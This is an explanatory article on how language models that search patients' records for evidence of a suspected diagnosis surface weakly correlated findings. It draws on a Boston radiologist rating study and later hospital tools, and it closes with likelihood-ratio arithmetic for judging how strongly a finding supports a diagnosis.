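# Weakly Correlated Evidence in Language-Model Diagnosis Support

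## How a language model searches a patient's record for support for a suspected diagnosis

Diagnosis-support software helps clinicians identify a patient's condition. In one form of it, a clinician names a suspected condition, the *query diagnosis*, and a language model searches the notes in the patient's medical record for findings that support it. The findings that the model copies or summarises are the *surfaced evidence*. *Weakly correlated evidence* is surfaced evidence that is true of the patient and plausibly linked to the query diagnosis, but so loosely or indirectly that it may not help. For example, a model may surface a shunt, a tube that surgeons implant to drain excess fluid from the brain, as support for intracranial hypotension, which is abnormally low pressure in the skull. A shunt can cause this condition by draining too much fluid, but its presence alone does not show that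 it has done so.

Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of search with radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Their paper, *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (electronic health records and large language models), was published in June 2024 in the proceedings of the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning. They had in mind an emergency department where a radiologist suspects a condition from a patient's brain scan, but the images may not be enough to confirm it or rule it out. For example, demyelination, the loss of the insulating sheath around nerve fibres, can look much like glioma, a brain tumour, on an ordinary MRI scan. The patient's history, somewhere in the record, might distinguish the two.

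Radiologists seldom have time to search a patient's record for relevant history. They depend on the form another clinician fills in to request the scan, which often omits that history. In *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) graded 1,291 emergency CT requests from one Shanghai hospital and judged only 22.2% adequate, close to the 23.6% found in an earlier study. Only 29% included the question the scan had to answer. Radiologists at that hospital must write a first report within half an hour of the scan.

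Reading the whole record would take a physician far longer than an emergency visit allows. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes available at 730,968 visits to two emergency departments in Wisconsin. The median rose from 5 notes in 2006 to 359 notes, or 58,662 words, in 2022. By then, nearly one patient in five arrived with a chart as long as *Moby Dick*. An emergency physician who takes on three new patients an hour has 20 minutes for each, including examination and treatment, so they can spend at most a few minutes on the chart.

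The notes are mostly free text. Patterson and colleagues counted progress notes, admission histories, discharge summaries, consultants' notes, nursing notes and records of telephone calls. The Boston notes also included reports on operations, tissue samples, heart tests and earlier scans. The notes are long, and Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* that a reader may also struggle to tell when something happened, because clinicians copy old text into new notes and findings from past and present visits appear side by side.

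### Language models, prompts and hallucination

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well which token comes next. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model. In record search, the prompt is typically one or more notes followed by a question or an instruction. The method of Ahsan and colleagues is "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples and nobody trained the model specially for the task.

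Language models sometimes hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces when it is uncertain, and attributes them to training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for summaries of medical records. It counts a statement as a hallucination if the source text does not support it, such as a procedure that no note mentions, and as an inaccuracy if it contradicts the source, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5.

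*Hallucinated evidence* is evidence that appears in the model's output but not in the notes. For one of the Boston patients, the query diagnosis was chemoradiation necrosis, the death of brain tissue after cancer treatment. The model's output included a history of the condition, which would have been highly relevant, but the patient's record contained no such history.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for testing factual grounding too strictly to allow for clinical reasoning, and argues that medical inference is not fabrication. If a note records a shunt and the model's output links it to a risk of low pressure, the finding is real and the link is an inference, which may be strong or weak. If no note records a shunt, the evidence is hallucinated, even if the medical link is sound.

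### Risk factors and signs

Ahsan and colleagues search for two types of evidence. A *risk factor* is a fact about a patient that is associated with a higher chance of getting a condition. A *sign* is a finding that suggests the patient has the condition now. They also count symptoms and findings on scans as signs.

Their example concerns intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. Suppose a patient recently had surgery in the posterior fossa, the compartment at the back of the skull that holds the cerebellum and brainstem, and now takes anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting. The patient is at risk of a haemorrhage but may not be having one. But if a scan shows fresh blood in the posterior fossa, the patient most likely has a haemorrhage already.

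A sign in the patient's recent notes suggests that the condition is present, while the same sign in a note from years ago suggests that the patient once had it. A radiologist would want to know about both but would interpret them differently.

Risk factors can be strong evidence for a diagnosis, and signs can be weak evidence when they have many possible causes. The radiologists in the Boston study put the combination of recent surgery and anticoagulants in their highest category of usefulness, because brain surgery always leaves some blood behind and the drugs make further bleeding more likely. Numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, by contrast, are signs of demyelination but have many other causes.

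### The two-step prompt

The program goes through the record one note at a time. To look for risk factors, it sends the model the note and asks whether the patient is at risk of the query diagnosis, with "Yes" and "No" as the only choices. If the model answers "No", the program asks nothing more about risk for that note. If the model answers "Yes", the program sends the note again and asks why the patient is at risk. The model's answer to this second question is the surfaced evidence.

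The program uses a parallel pair of prompts to find signs of the diagnosis. It first prompts the model to say whether the patient has the diagnosis and, if the answer is "Yes", then prompts it to extract the signs from the note. The clinician sees the risk factors and the signs together. For the patient who had surgery and then anticoagulants, the model should answer "Yes" to the question about risk, give those two facts as the reason, and answer "No" to the question about present haemorrhage unless the note also describes one.

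Ahsan and colleagues used separate prompts for the answer and its explanation because a single prompt for both produced many false positives. With separate prompts, the method can return nothing when a note contains no relevant evidence. But neither prompt has the model rate how strongly a finding supports the diagnosis. The first allows only "Yes" or "No", so a note that makes the diagnosis slightly more likely and a note that all but proves it can both produce a "Yes". The wording of the follow-up prompt then presupposes that the patient is at risk.

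Flan-T5 XXL, with about 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Mistral-Instruct, with 7 billion, were small even for their time. Privacy law and hospital policy limited the team to models that could run on the hospital's own machines, and the team also wanted other researchers to be able to repeat the work. They fed in the notes in pieces of 750 tokens, including the prompt. At that size, a chart of about 98,000 tokens, the median length Patterson and colleagues found in 2022, would need more than 130 pieces.

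A yes-or-no filter can also exclude useful notes. To estimate how often this happens, radiologists tagged the diagnoses that appeared in 20 patients' reports over the year after a given scan, then marked 200 earlier notes that contained evidence for those diagnoses. Flan-T5 identified 70.0% of these notes and Mistral-Instruct identified 58.2%.

### The older retrieval method

For comparison, Ahsan and colleagues built CBERT, a search tool of the kind used before large language models. It is named after ClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical notes. ClinicalBERT turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for sentences with similar content.

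The tool starts with a list of risk factors for the suspected diagnosis. To get this list, the team sent GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, only the name of the condition and no patient data. For pneumocephalus, or air inside the skull, the list included head injury, skull fracture, brain surgery, meningitis and diving accidents. The tool puts the list into one sentence of the form "Risk factors of pneumocephalus include ...", computes its embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of the sentences in the patient's notes. It returns the 20 most similar sentences.

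The tool returns 20 sentences whether the record holds fifty relevant ones or none, and the team acknowledges that the number is arbitrary. Similarity is also only a rough guide to relevance, since a sentence can resemble a list of risk factors without being relevant to the patient's present problem. Because notes are often badly formatted, the tool may also return a long passage with only one useful phrase. In one case, the language model output only that the patient had a traumatic brain injury, while CBERT returned a passage that also covered a liver wound, orthopaedic repairs, pain control and monitoring orders.

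CBERT copies text, so it cannot hallucinate. It also found 80.4% of the 200 marked notes, more than either language model, but the radiologists judged a larger share of the language models' evidence useful.

In one case they preferred CBERT because, for a query diagnosis of demyelination, it returned passages from a pathology report indicating that the patient had a glioma instead. The two-step prompt is limited to reasons why the patient has or is at risk of the query diagnosis, so it has no step for finding evidence against it. A similarity search, by contrast, may rank a sentence that rules out demyelination as high as one that supports it.

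### Record search in hospitals in 2026

Clinicians now use language models to search records in their ordinary work, and these models are much stronger than those in the Boston study. Duke University's health system runs Scout, a tool that answers questions about a single patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks on the records of 37,002 patients between September 2025 and early August 2026. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts on July 9, 2026, and 1,768 people used it for the first time in the following 29 days. The median response took about 40 seconds.

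Direct clinical care accounted for 92.5% of the tasks. Users most often asked for a summary or synthesis (40.4% of tasks), while they asked for particular facts in 15.9% and for a judgement or calculation, such as a risk assessment, in 14.7%. Duke says Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but one clinician asked it for a patient's osteoporosis history, including risk factors, which is close to searching for support for a named condition. The study has no category for requests that name a suspected diagnosis, so their frequency at Duke is unknown.

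Stanford's ChatEHR tool had 1,075 trained users and more than 23,000 sessions in the three months after its general release, and diagnostic radiology was among the departments that used it most. Other teams are building tools specifically for radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows*, researchers in St. Louis used GPT-5-mini to summarise the histories of 50 cancer patients with 97.9% accuracy, but had not yet tried the system in a clinic.

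Earlier tools worked through a record in pieces of 750 tokens. ChatEHR instead loads the patient's timeline into the model's context window, the amount of text that a model can process at once, and splits the timeline only when it is too long. Scout uses agentic retrieval, in which the model runs a series of searches and each result can prompt another. Similarity search is still used as a first stage, to select passages for a language model to work from. Cahoon and colleagues found that this combination recovered at least as many relevant facts as filling the context window with the latest notes, with 69% fewer tokens, and that agentic search did no better.

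*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians finished tasks 37.6% faster with Scout than with the record alone, in a trial with 20 participants and 200 cases. Experts who did not know which method the clinicians had used rated the accuracy, completeness and relevance of the work done with Scout as no worse. However, they rated whole tasks, so work they rated as good could still include a few findings of little value.

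Hallucination has become rare by some measures. Cahoon and colleagues checked the facts in a sample of answers from 2025 and 2026 models and found that 99.2% were faithful to the record. Omission was the larger problem, since even the best system missed about a fifth of the facts it should have found. Shah and colleagues, however, report an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary from Stanford's ChatEHR. The two results are hard to compare because a summary contains many facts and an automated check counted the ChatEHR errors. At Duke, manual reviewers found that the patient's chart supported most of the claims an automated check had flagged as errors.

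Scout also attaches a citation to every claim, and clicking the citation opens the source note. This makes hallucinated evidence easier to catch. It helps much less with evidence that is true but weak. For the patient with a shunt, the citation would lead to a note that correctly records the shunt, but the clinician would still have to decide whether the shunt makes low pressure in the skull any more likely.

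## What radiologists meant by weakly correlated evidence

Three radiologists in the Boston study rated the relevance of every item the programs found. Ahsan and colleagues gave them a scale that included a grade called "weak correlation", for evidence whose link to the query diagnosis was plausible but weak. All three radiologists specialised in brain imaging, with 25, 15 and 8 years of experience, and only one had worked on a language-model project before.

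### How the radiologists rated the evidence

The records came from patients admitted to the emergency room at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between 2010 and 2015, and from intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also in Boston, between 2001 and 2012. The Beth Israel records are in a public database called MIMIC-III. The team wanted long records and cases in which the diagnosis was probably still open, so they chose patients who had at least ten notes and a brain scan within 48 hours of an emergency or urgent-care visit.

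One radiologist read the scan reports of ten patients from each hospital and listed the diagnoses discussed in them. To limit the work of rating, the team dropped diagnoses with more than 20 pieces of evidence, then drew eight patient-diagnosis pairs from each hospital. The diagnoses ranged from stroke and brain tumour to sinusitis. Flan-T5 returned 184 pieces of evidence for the 16 pairs, and Mistral-Instruct returned 135. The cap may have removed the searches in which the models were least selective, and some of the weakest evidence with them.

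The team asked the radiologists to imagine that an emergency patient's scan had made them suspect the query diagnosis. For each item, the radiologists first checked whether the evidence was in the note. The rating software highlighted any sentence whose embedding closely matched that of the surfaced text, and if the highlighted sentence did not fit, the radiologist read the whole note. They also did this for CBERT, even though it can only copy text from the note, so that they would not know which program an item came from.

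If the evidence was in the note, the radiologists graded its relevance. The first version of the paper, from September 2023, covered Flan-T5 and CBERT and used four grades: not useful (0), weak correlation (1), useful (2) and very useful (3). The final version added Mistral-Instruct and a fifth grade, "partially useful", for items that combined several reasons, only some of them relevant.

To see how far the radiologists agreed, the team had all three grade the same ten items. These came from one Brigham patient, with chemoradiation necrosis as the query diagnosis. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of radiologists was 0.68. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

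κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two radiologists give the same grade to eight items out of ten and would have agreed on four by chance. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. If they had differed on one more item, kappa would have fallen to 0.5.

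So 0.68 is respectable, but it is based on very little data. Ordinary kappa also counts every disagreement equally, so a split between "weak correlation" and "useful" lowers it as much as one between "not useful" and "very useful". It therefore does not measure how consistently radiologists would identify weakly correlated evidence in particular.

### Ratings and checking times

Weakly correlated evidence made up 23.0% of what Flan-T5 surfaced in one hospital's records and 18.5% in the other's. For CBERT, the shares were 21.2% and 21.1%, respectively. In the table, these figures come from the first version of the paper, and the rest come from the final version.

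| Program | Useful (MIMIC-III) | Useful (Brigham) | Weakly correlated (two hospitals) | Hallucinated (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 47.7% | 59.0% | less than the other two | 4.9% |
| Flan-T5 | 41.5% | 48.4% | 23.0% and 18.5% | 9.4% |
| CBERT | 34.4% | 39.7% | 21.2% and 21.1% | none (copies only) |

CBERT retrieves sentences rather than writing them, so weakly correlated evidence is not limited to models that generate text. The comparison does not fully separate CBERT from such models, though, because CBERT searched with a list of risk factors that GPT-3.5 had written. A program that searches for sentences resembling a list of risk factors will return some that are only remotely related to them. At a rate of 21%, about four of the 20 sentences that CBERT returns for each search would be weakly correlated.

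Mistral-Instruct produced fewer weak correlations than Flan-T5 despite being the smaller model, so size alone does not explain the rate. The percentages can also include the same fact more than once. The team found at least one risk factor that a model had surfaced from several of a patient's notes.

Radiologists took about 35 seconds to check an item from Flan-T5 and 21 seconds for one from CBERT, but 129 seconds for a hallucinated item. The difference makes sense because a reader can stop after finding the right sentence, but has to go through the whole note to be sure there isn't one. Weakly correlated evidence is in the note, so confirming it should be quick, and the remaining work is deciding how much it matters to the diagnosis.

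Even quick checks take minutes in total. Flan-T5 returned between 11 and 12 items per search on average, which at 35 seconds each would take nearly seven minutes to check. CBERT's 20 sentences would take seven minutes. Both estimates include time spent answering the study's questions, which a clinician at work would not have to do, but an emergency physician with 20 minutes for a patient could hardly spend a third of that time on one suspected diagnosis.

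### Four examples and the radiologists' reasons

For one patient, the query diagnosis was pneumocephalus, or air inside the skull, and the surfaced evidence was that the patient had been in a motorcycle accident. The radiologists explained that a head injury is an important risk factor for pneumocephalus and that a motorcycle accident makes a head injury more likely. But the surfaced text did not mention a head injury, and not every motorcycle accident causes one.

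A model surfaced another patient's history of several heart operations as support for intracranial haemorrhage. The radiologists thought the operations might mean that the patient took anticoagulants or had poor heart function, either of which could make bleeding in the skull more likely. The evidence they graded "very useful" for the same diagnosis also involved surgery and anticoagulants. But that surgery was recent and on the brain, and the surfaced text stated that the patient was taking anticoagulants, so a reader didn't have to infer it from the surgery.

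The shunt in the third example was a ventriculoperitoneal shunt, which runs from the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, to the abdomen. The radiologists accepted that it may drain too much cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid that surrounds the brain and spinal cord, but most of the time a shunt works as intended.

In the last example, the radiologists worked backwards from a treatment to the disease it might have been for. The query diagnosis was craniopharyngioma, a benign tumour that grows near the pituitary gland at the base of the brain. The surfaced evidence, written in clinical shorthand, listed two resections (operations to remove tissue), a shunt, and panhypopituitarism, in which the pituitary stops making most or all of its hormones. The radiologists reasoned that surgeons had removed something and the pituitary had failed, so there had probably been a tumour involving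 the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland, but it "may or may not have been craniopharyngioma". Pituitary adenomas, which are much more common, grow in the same place.

Ahsan and colleagues describe the connections in such examples as "plausible but somewhat removed (or weak)". Remoteness and weakness are different properties, although they often occur together. The motorcycle accident is remote because it matters only if the rider hurt their head. A sedentary lifestyle, which GPT-3.5 listed as a risk factor for stroke, doesn't depend on a further event in this way, but it is weak evidence because so many people are sedentary that a radiologist learns little about a particular patient from it. The grade's wording covers both kinds of evidence, but the published examples all lean towards the remote kind.

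The grade records a specialist's opinion that the finding is in the note, that it has a real medical link to the query diagnosis, and that on its own it would do little to show whether the patient has that diagnosis. The word "correlation" may mislead, because nobody computed a correlation between shunts and low pressure, or between heart surgery and haemorrhage. A likelihood ratio, which compares how common a finding is in patients with and without the diagnosis, would measure how strongly the finding counts for or against it.

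### Borders with other kinds of evidence

Evidence counts as weakly correlated only if a specialist finds its link to the suspected condition plausible. For a patient with suspected small vessel disease, which damages the smallest arteries of the brain, a model surfaced a risk of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. The radiologists graded it "not useful". A reader might still argue for a connection, since endocarditis can send clots to the brain and cause strokes, but almost any two facts about a sick patient can be connected in enough steps. The scale has no rule for how many steps are too many, so radiologists have to separate weakly correlated from irrelevant evidence by judging what would be worth considering in practice.

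A "partially useful" item combines useful reasons with ones that are not. One item for suspected chemoradiation necrosis listed the patient's seizures, brain abscess, radiation treatment and use of Temodar, a chemotherapy drug. The radiologists considered the two treatments useful and the seizures and abscess irrelevant. If an item combined a weak reason with an irrelevant one, the scale would not determine its grade. Because each reason has its own strength, it would be sensible to split such an item and grade the parts separately.

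Uncertainty alone does not make evidence weak. For suspected cerebral infarction (death of brain tissue from a blocked blood supply), a model presented evidence of a calcified clot obstructing branches of a brain artery. Calcium takes time to build up, so the clot might have been there for years and the patient might not be having an infarction now. The radiologists still graded the evidence "useful". A clot in a brain artery bears directly on infarction, and the doubt was about timing. In the craniopharyngioma case, the doubt was about which disease the patient had, which is what the radiologist wants to know.

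Strong evidence can also count against a diagnosis. In the demyelination case where the radiologists preferred CBERT, every passage they graded useful or very useful came from the pathology report, which pointed to glioma instead. "Useful" therefore meant that the evidence would inform the diagnosis, whether it supported it or not. Some of CBERT's score in the table comes from evidence against the diagnosis, so the table does not strictly compare how well the programs found supporting evidence.

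Signs are harder to grade than the published examples suggest. Flan-T5 hallucinated numbness and tingling in the arms and legs as signs of demyelination; the patient's notes recorded neither. If the notes had recorded them, a radiologist would have had to choose between "useful" and "weak correlation", because these symptoms have many other causes. The choice might depend on the rest of the record. Similarly, a shunt would deserve more attention in a patient whose headaches came on when they stood up, a typical symptom of low pressure in the skull. The radiologists graded each item separately, so their grades describe what each finding contributes alone.

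#### Hallucinated evidence

For one patient with suspected intracranial haemorrhage, a model's output included a brain tumour, which can bleed, but the patient's note recorded no tumour. Another output, for suspected small vessel disease, mentioned "a lot of medications" that can cause it. This claim was vague enough to be mistaken for weakly correlated evidence, and a radiologist had to search the note to find that it listed no such drugs.

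A follow-up study with some of the same researchers shows why the Boston team was right to check the note before grading relevance. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024), four clinicians graded evidence from intensive-care records, and the grades again included "weakly correlated". The clinicians skimmed each record first but were encouraged not to return to it while grading. Afterwards, a clinician checked the model's paraphrased evidence against the source reports and found five hallucinations. The original graders had rated three of them "useful" and two "weakly correlated".

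One of the hallucinated items concerned a bleeding lesion of the colon, which the report said the patient no longer had. The item had once been true, but it still counts as hallucinated under the Boston rule because the note in question does not support it, although a note from the previous month might have. An accurate finding can therefore become false as the patient's condition changes, even if its wording stays the same.

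#### True findings with false explanations

A model can also connect a true finding to the diagnosis through a mechanism that does not exist. The Boston team saw this in early trials of other prompts, when it asked about conditions that the patients did not have. In one output, Mistral-Instruct linked pneumocephalus (air inside the skull) to a cool bath, ice packs and a fan, none of which can cause it. In another trial, the output linked encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) to a feeding tube in the patient's small intestine, on the grounds that the tube could be pulled out of the body "and into the brain".

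Evidence like this is irrelevant, even if the finding is true. With weakly correlated evidence, a doctor can explain how the finding leads to the diagnosed condition in some patients. For example, a shunt can sometimes drain too much.

However, a finding can be correlated with a diagnosis even when the output's explanation is wrong. Mistral-Instruct also listed a breathing tube as a risk factor for stroke, explaining that someone might position it badly. That explanation is far-fetched, but patients who need a breathing tube are often gravely ill, and some need one because they have had a stroke. The tube may therefore be associated with a higher chance of stroke for reasons the output did not mention. None of the grades fits a real correlation with a false explanation. A careful reader would reject the explanation and judge the finding separately.

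### Correct for a population, of little use for a patient

Ahsan and colleagues suggest that a model could be "correct" to surface weakly correlated evidence from the viewpoint of epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, but incorrect, or at least unhelpful, to a clinician with one patient.

Among thousands of people, pneumocephalus will be more common in those who have just had a motorcycle accident than in those who have not. An epidemiologist would be right to record this association, and a hospital might use it to plan its trauma service. But a radiologist is reading a scan of one rider's head. If the scan shows something that looks like air, the radiologist needs to know whether the skull is fractured or a surgeon has recently opened it. The accident is a reason to look for a fracture, but it can't substitute for finding one.

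The two viewpoints are compatible, since clinicians use facts about populations all the time. Anticoagulants matter for a suspected haemorrhage because people who take them bleed more. Clinicians can look up whether something is a risk factor in general, but whether it helps with a particular patient depends on how large the extra risk is and on what the clinician already knows.

Recent models still do much better with general knowledge than with particular patients. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test of ten models on 1,536 Chinese-language items written by physicians. Scores ranged from 0.975 to 0.997 for knowledge of guidelines, but only from 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory cases. In those cases, the models' mean score was 0.770 for picking out the clinical information and 0.165 for matching it to the right evidence.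 These results suggest that knowing the associations is no longer the main difficulty. However, the test did not include grading how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis, so it cannot show how often the models would offer weak links.

### Later ratings and current models

Flan-T5 dates from 2022 and Mistral-Instruct from 2023, and no published study appears to have repeated the radiologists' rating on current models. We therefore don't know how much of the evidence surfaced by a 2026 model is weakly correlated. That share may not have fallen along with hallucination, because a model can be faithful to the notes and still surface weakly correlated evidence, such as every mention of a shunt.

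McInerney and colleagues came closest to a repeat, but they also used Flan-T5. They had it search for evidence of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), then tried different ways of ranking what it found. When they ranked the evidence by the model's confidence in its own wording, clinicians graded 24.2% of it useful or very useful. They also trained a second model on patients' later diagnoses and ranked each item by how much it changed that model's predicted risk. This raised the share to 37.8%, with less weakly correlated and irrelevant evidence. So a good part of the problem may lie in how the evidence is selected, and a better ranking can reduce it without a better language model.

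The samples are small, about 55 items for each method. Under the confidence ranking, one clinician graded 5.0% of the items useful and another 50.0%, but they saw different patients and the second graded only six items. The clinicians also graded each item separately for all three conditions, and the researchers kept the highest grade. An item that was weakly correlated with cancer but useful for pneumonia counted as useful, so the count of weakly correlated items would be lower than in a search for cancer alone.

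In studies of newer models, radiologists have mostly rated other qualities. AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* describes a trial in which 20 radiologists compared clinicians' reasons for requesting a scan with fuller versions that language models wrote from the patients' notes. The radiologists scored each version for comprehensiveness, factuality and conciseness, and ranked the versions for usefulness. A mention of a shunt could score well on all three and still contribute almost nothing to the diagnosis.

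In *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), physicians did judge the relevance of evidence from a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model extracted passages from written medical cases, and the physicians checked a sample for whether each passage was relevant to the diagnosis and helped to distinguish it from the alternatives. The researchers describe this review as a plausibility check. GPT-5.2's task was also much easier than the one in Boston, because the researchers gave it the correct diagnosis and told it to copy the few most important clues from cases already condensed for publication. In practice, a clinician's suspected diagnosis may be wrong, and a model searching hundreds of ordinary notes may find only weak evidence for it, such as an old operation or a motorcycle accident.

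## How strongly a finding supports a diagnosis

A finding supports a diagnosis if it is more common in patients who have the condition than in patients who don't. Doctors can quantify this difference, and the arithmetic they use for blood tests and screening questionnaires works equally well for a line in a patient's notes.

### Base rates, odds and likelihood ratios

The *base rate* is the probability of the diagnosis in patients like this one before anyone considers the finding. The calculation is easier with odds, which compare the chance that a patient has the condition with the chance that they do not:

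odds = probability / (1 − probability)

A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common the finding is in patients with the diagnosis than in those without it:

likelihood ratio = share of patients with the diagnosis who have the finding / share of patients without the diagnosis who have the finding

To combine the two, a clinician multiplies them:

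posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds once the clinician knows about the finding. A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the diagnosis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Balayla (2020) points out in *Theorems on the Geometric Definition of the Positive Likelihood Ratio (LR+)* that a ratio close to 1 hardly changes the probability.

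*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives an example of how much the base rate matters. A test for mild cognitive impairment detects 80% of people who have it and wrongly flags 5% of people who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. About 1% of the population has the impairment, so among 10,000 people the test would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 495. Only 14% of those flagged would have the impairment. About 5% of people over 60 have it, so in that group the figure would be 46%.

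| Likelihood ratio | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 7% | 39% |
| 5 | 5% | 21% | 68% |
| 16 | 14% | 46% | 87% |

A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of a diagnosis from a base rate of 5% to about 7%, or from a base rate of 30% to about 39%. So weak evidence makes more difference when the diagnosis is already a serious possibility, as it usually is when a radiologist suspects it from a scan.

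The right base rate is the one for the individual patient. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* describes a questionnaire on which a positive answer raises the probability of alcohol dependence from 6% to 25%. Both figures are averages for everyone screened, and a family history of dependence would change both for a particular person. With a likelihood ratio, the clinician can start from that person's own risk instead. The Boston radiologists had to imagine the scan that had raised their suspicion, and the study gave them no base rate, so two of them could have agreed about how much a finding adds while picturing quite different patients.

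### From a population to one patient

Epidemiologists usually report how strongly a risk factor and a disease go together as an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a likelihood ratio. The odds ratio compares the odds of having the risk factor among people with the disease with the same odds among people without it. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, write it in terms of two shares:

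OR = [TPF / (1 − TPF)] × [(1 − FPF) / FPF]

The true positive fraction (TPF) is the share of people with the disease who have the risk factor. The false positive fraction (FPF) is the share of people without the disease who have the risk factor. The likelihood ratio is TPF / FPF.

For example, a risk factor might have an odds ratio of 2 and be present in 30% of people without a disease. Among those people, the odds of having the risk factor are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Among people with the disease, the odds are twice that, about 0.86, so about 46% have the risk factor. The likelihood ratio is then 0.46 / 0.30, or about 1.54. If the base rate of the disease is 5%, finding the risk factor changes the odds of disease from 1 to 19 to about 1.54 to 19, which raises the probability to about 7.5%.

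Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have the disease, and 23 of those have the risk factor. Of the 950 without the disease, 285 have the risk factor, which makes 308 patients with the risk factor in total. An epidemiologist would be right to report that people with the risk factor get the disease nearly twice as often as people without it (7.5% against 3.9%). But a clinician who diagnosed the disease in all 308 would be wrong about 285 of them, or more than nine in ten.

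Rearranging the formula of Pepe and colleagues shows when the two ratios come apart:

likelihood ratio = OR / [1 + (OR − 1) × FPF]

If the risk factor is rare, the likelihood ratio is almost as large as the odds ratio, but it falls towards 1 as the risk factor becomes more common among people without the disease. With an odds ratio of 2, the likelihood ratio is 1.98 if 1% of people without the disease have the risk factor and 1.11 if 80% do. A sedentary lifestyle is poor evidence of a stroke because it is common among people who have not had a stroke.

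Epidemiologists would consider an odds ratio of 3 strong. It is about the odds ratio between oestrogen-only replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. But Pepe and colleagues calculate that a marker with this odds ratio that flags 10% of healthy people finds only 25% of cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If it finds 80% of cases, it also flags almost 60% of healthy people, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.4. In another of their examples, with made-up data, a marker has an odds ratio of about 507 in both men and women but flags 6% of healthy men and 3% of healthy women. Its likelihood ratio is about 16 in men and 31 in women. A published odds ratio is therefore not enough to determine how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis, even if the study's population resembles the patients in an emergency department.

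Wald, Hackshaw and Frost raised the same problem in 1999 in a *British Medical Journal* article on when a risk factor can be a worthwhile screening test. Noble and Bourret (2026), in *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse*, quote a figure from it. Suppose the odds of disease are 200 times as high in the fifth of people with the highest values of some measurement as in the fifth with the lowest. A test based on this measurement that flagged 5% of unaffected people would find at most about 56% of those affected, provided that the values follow a bell curve of similar width in both groups. The 200-fold figure compares only the two ends of the distribution and leaves out the people in the middle.

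*Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) applies this reasoning to scores that add up the effects of many small genetic differences. Across 28 common diseases, the median score identified 11% of affected people while flagging 5% of the others, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 3 between the top and bottom fifths of scores. Identifying 80% of affected people while still flagging 5% of the others would require an odds ratio of 2,284. If 10% of people get a disease, being flagged by the median score raises a person's probability of getting it to about 20%.

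That work was about screening, though, and a screening test has to find most of the people who have the disease. A radiologist who already suspects a disease in a particular patient needs only to know how much a finding from the notes adds to that suspicion. The measurement in Wald's example finds 56% of cases and flags 5% of other people, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11. That is strong evidence, since it would raise a patient's probability of disease from 5% to 37%. Suppose instead that 5% of patients with some condition have a particular finding and only 0.1% of other patients do. As a screening test it would miss 95% of cases, but for the few patients who have the finding, the likelihood ratio is 50.

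Surfaced evidence can therefore be useful even if it would make a poor screening test. For example, recent brain surgery can be important evidence of bleeding inside the skull, even though most people with such bleeding have not just had brain surgery. The typical genetic score is weak both as a screening test and as evidence for a diagnosis, because its likelihood ratio is only 2.2.

Even a finding with a high likelihood ratio will sometimes raise the probability of a diagnosis that the patient does not have. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) describes a patient whose probability of cancer rises from 5% to 30% after a screening test and then falls to 1% after a more definitive one. By Benish's measure, the screening test gave negative information about this patient because it moved the probability away from its final value.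 Yet the test correctly placed the patient in a group of whom 30% have cancer, and this patient turned out to be one of the other 70%. Likewise, an accurate note about a shunt can correctly raise the probability of abnormal pressure in a patient whose pressure proves to be normal.

### The comparison diagnosis

The definition of a likelihood ratio refers to "patients without the diagnosis", who can have many different conditions, but a clinician is often deciding between two or three. The *comparison diagnosis* is the alternative against which the clinician measures a finding's support for the query diagnosis. The same finding can strongly support the query diagnosis against one alternative and be nearly useless against another.

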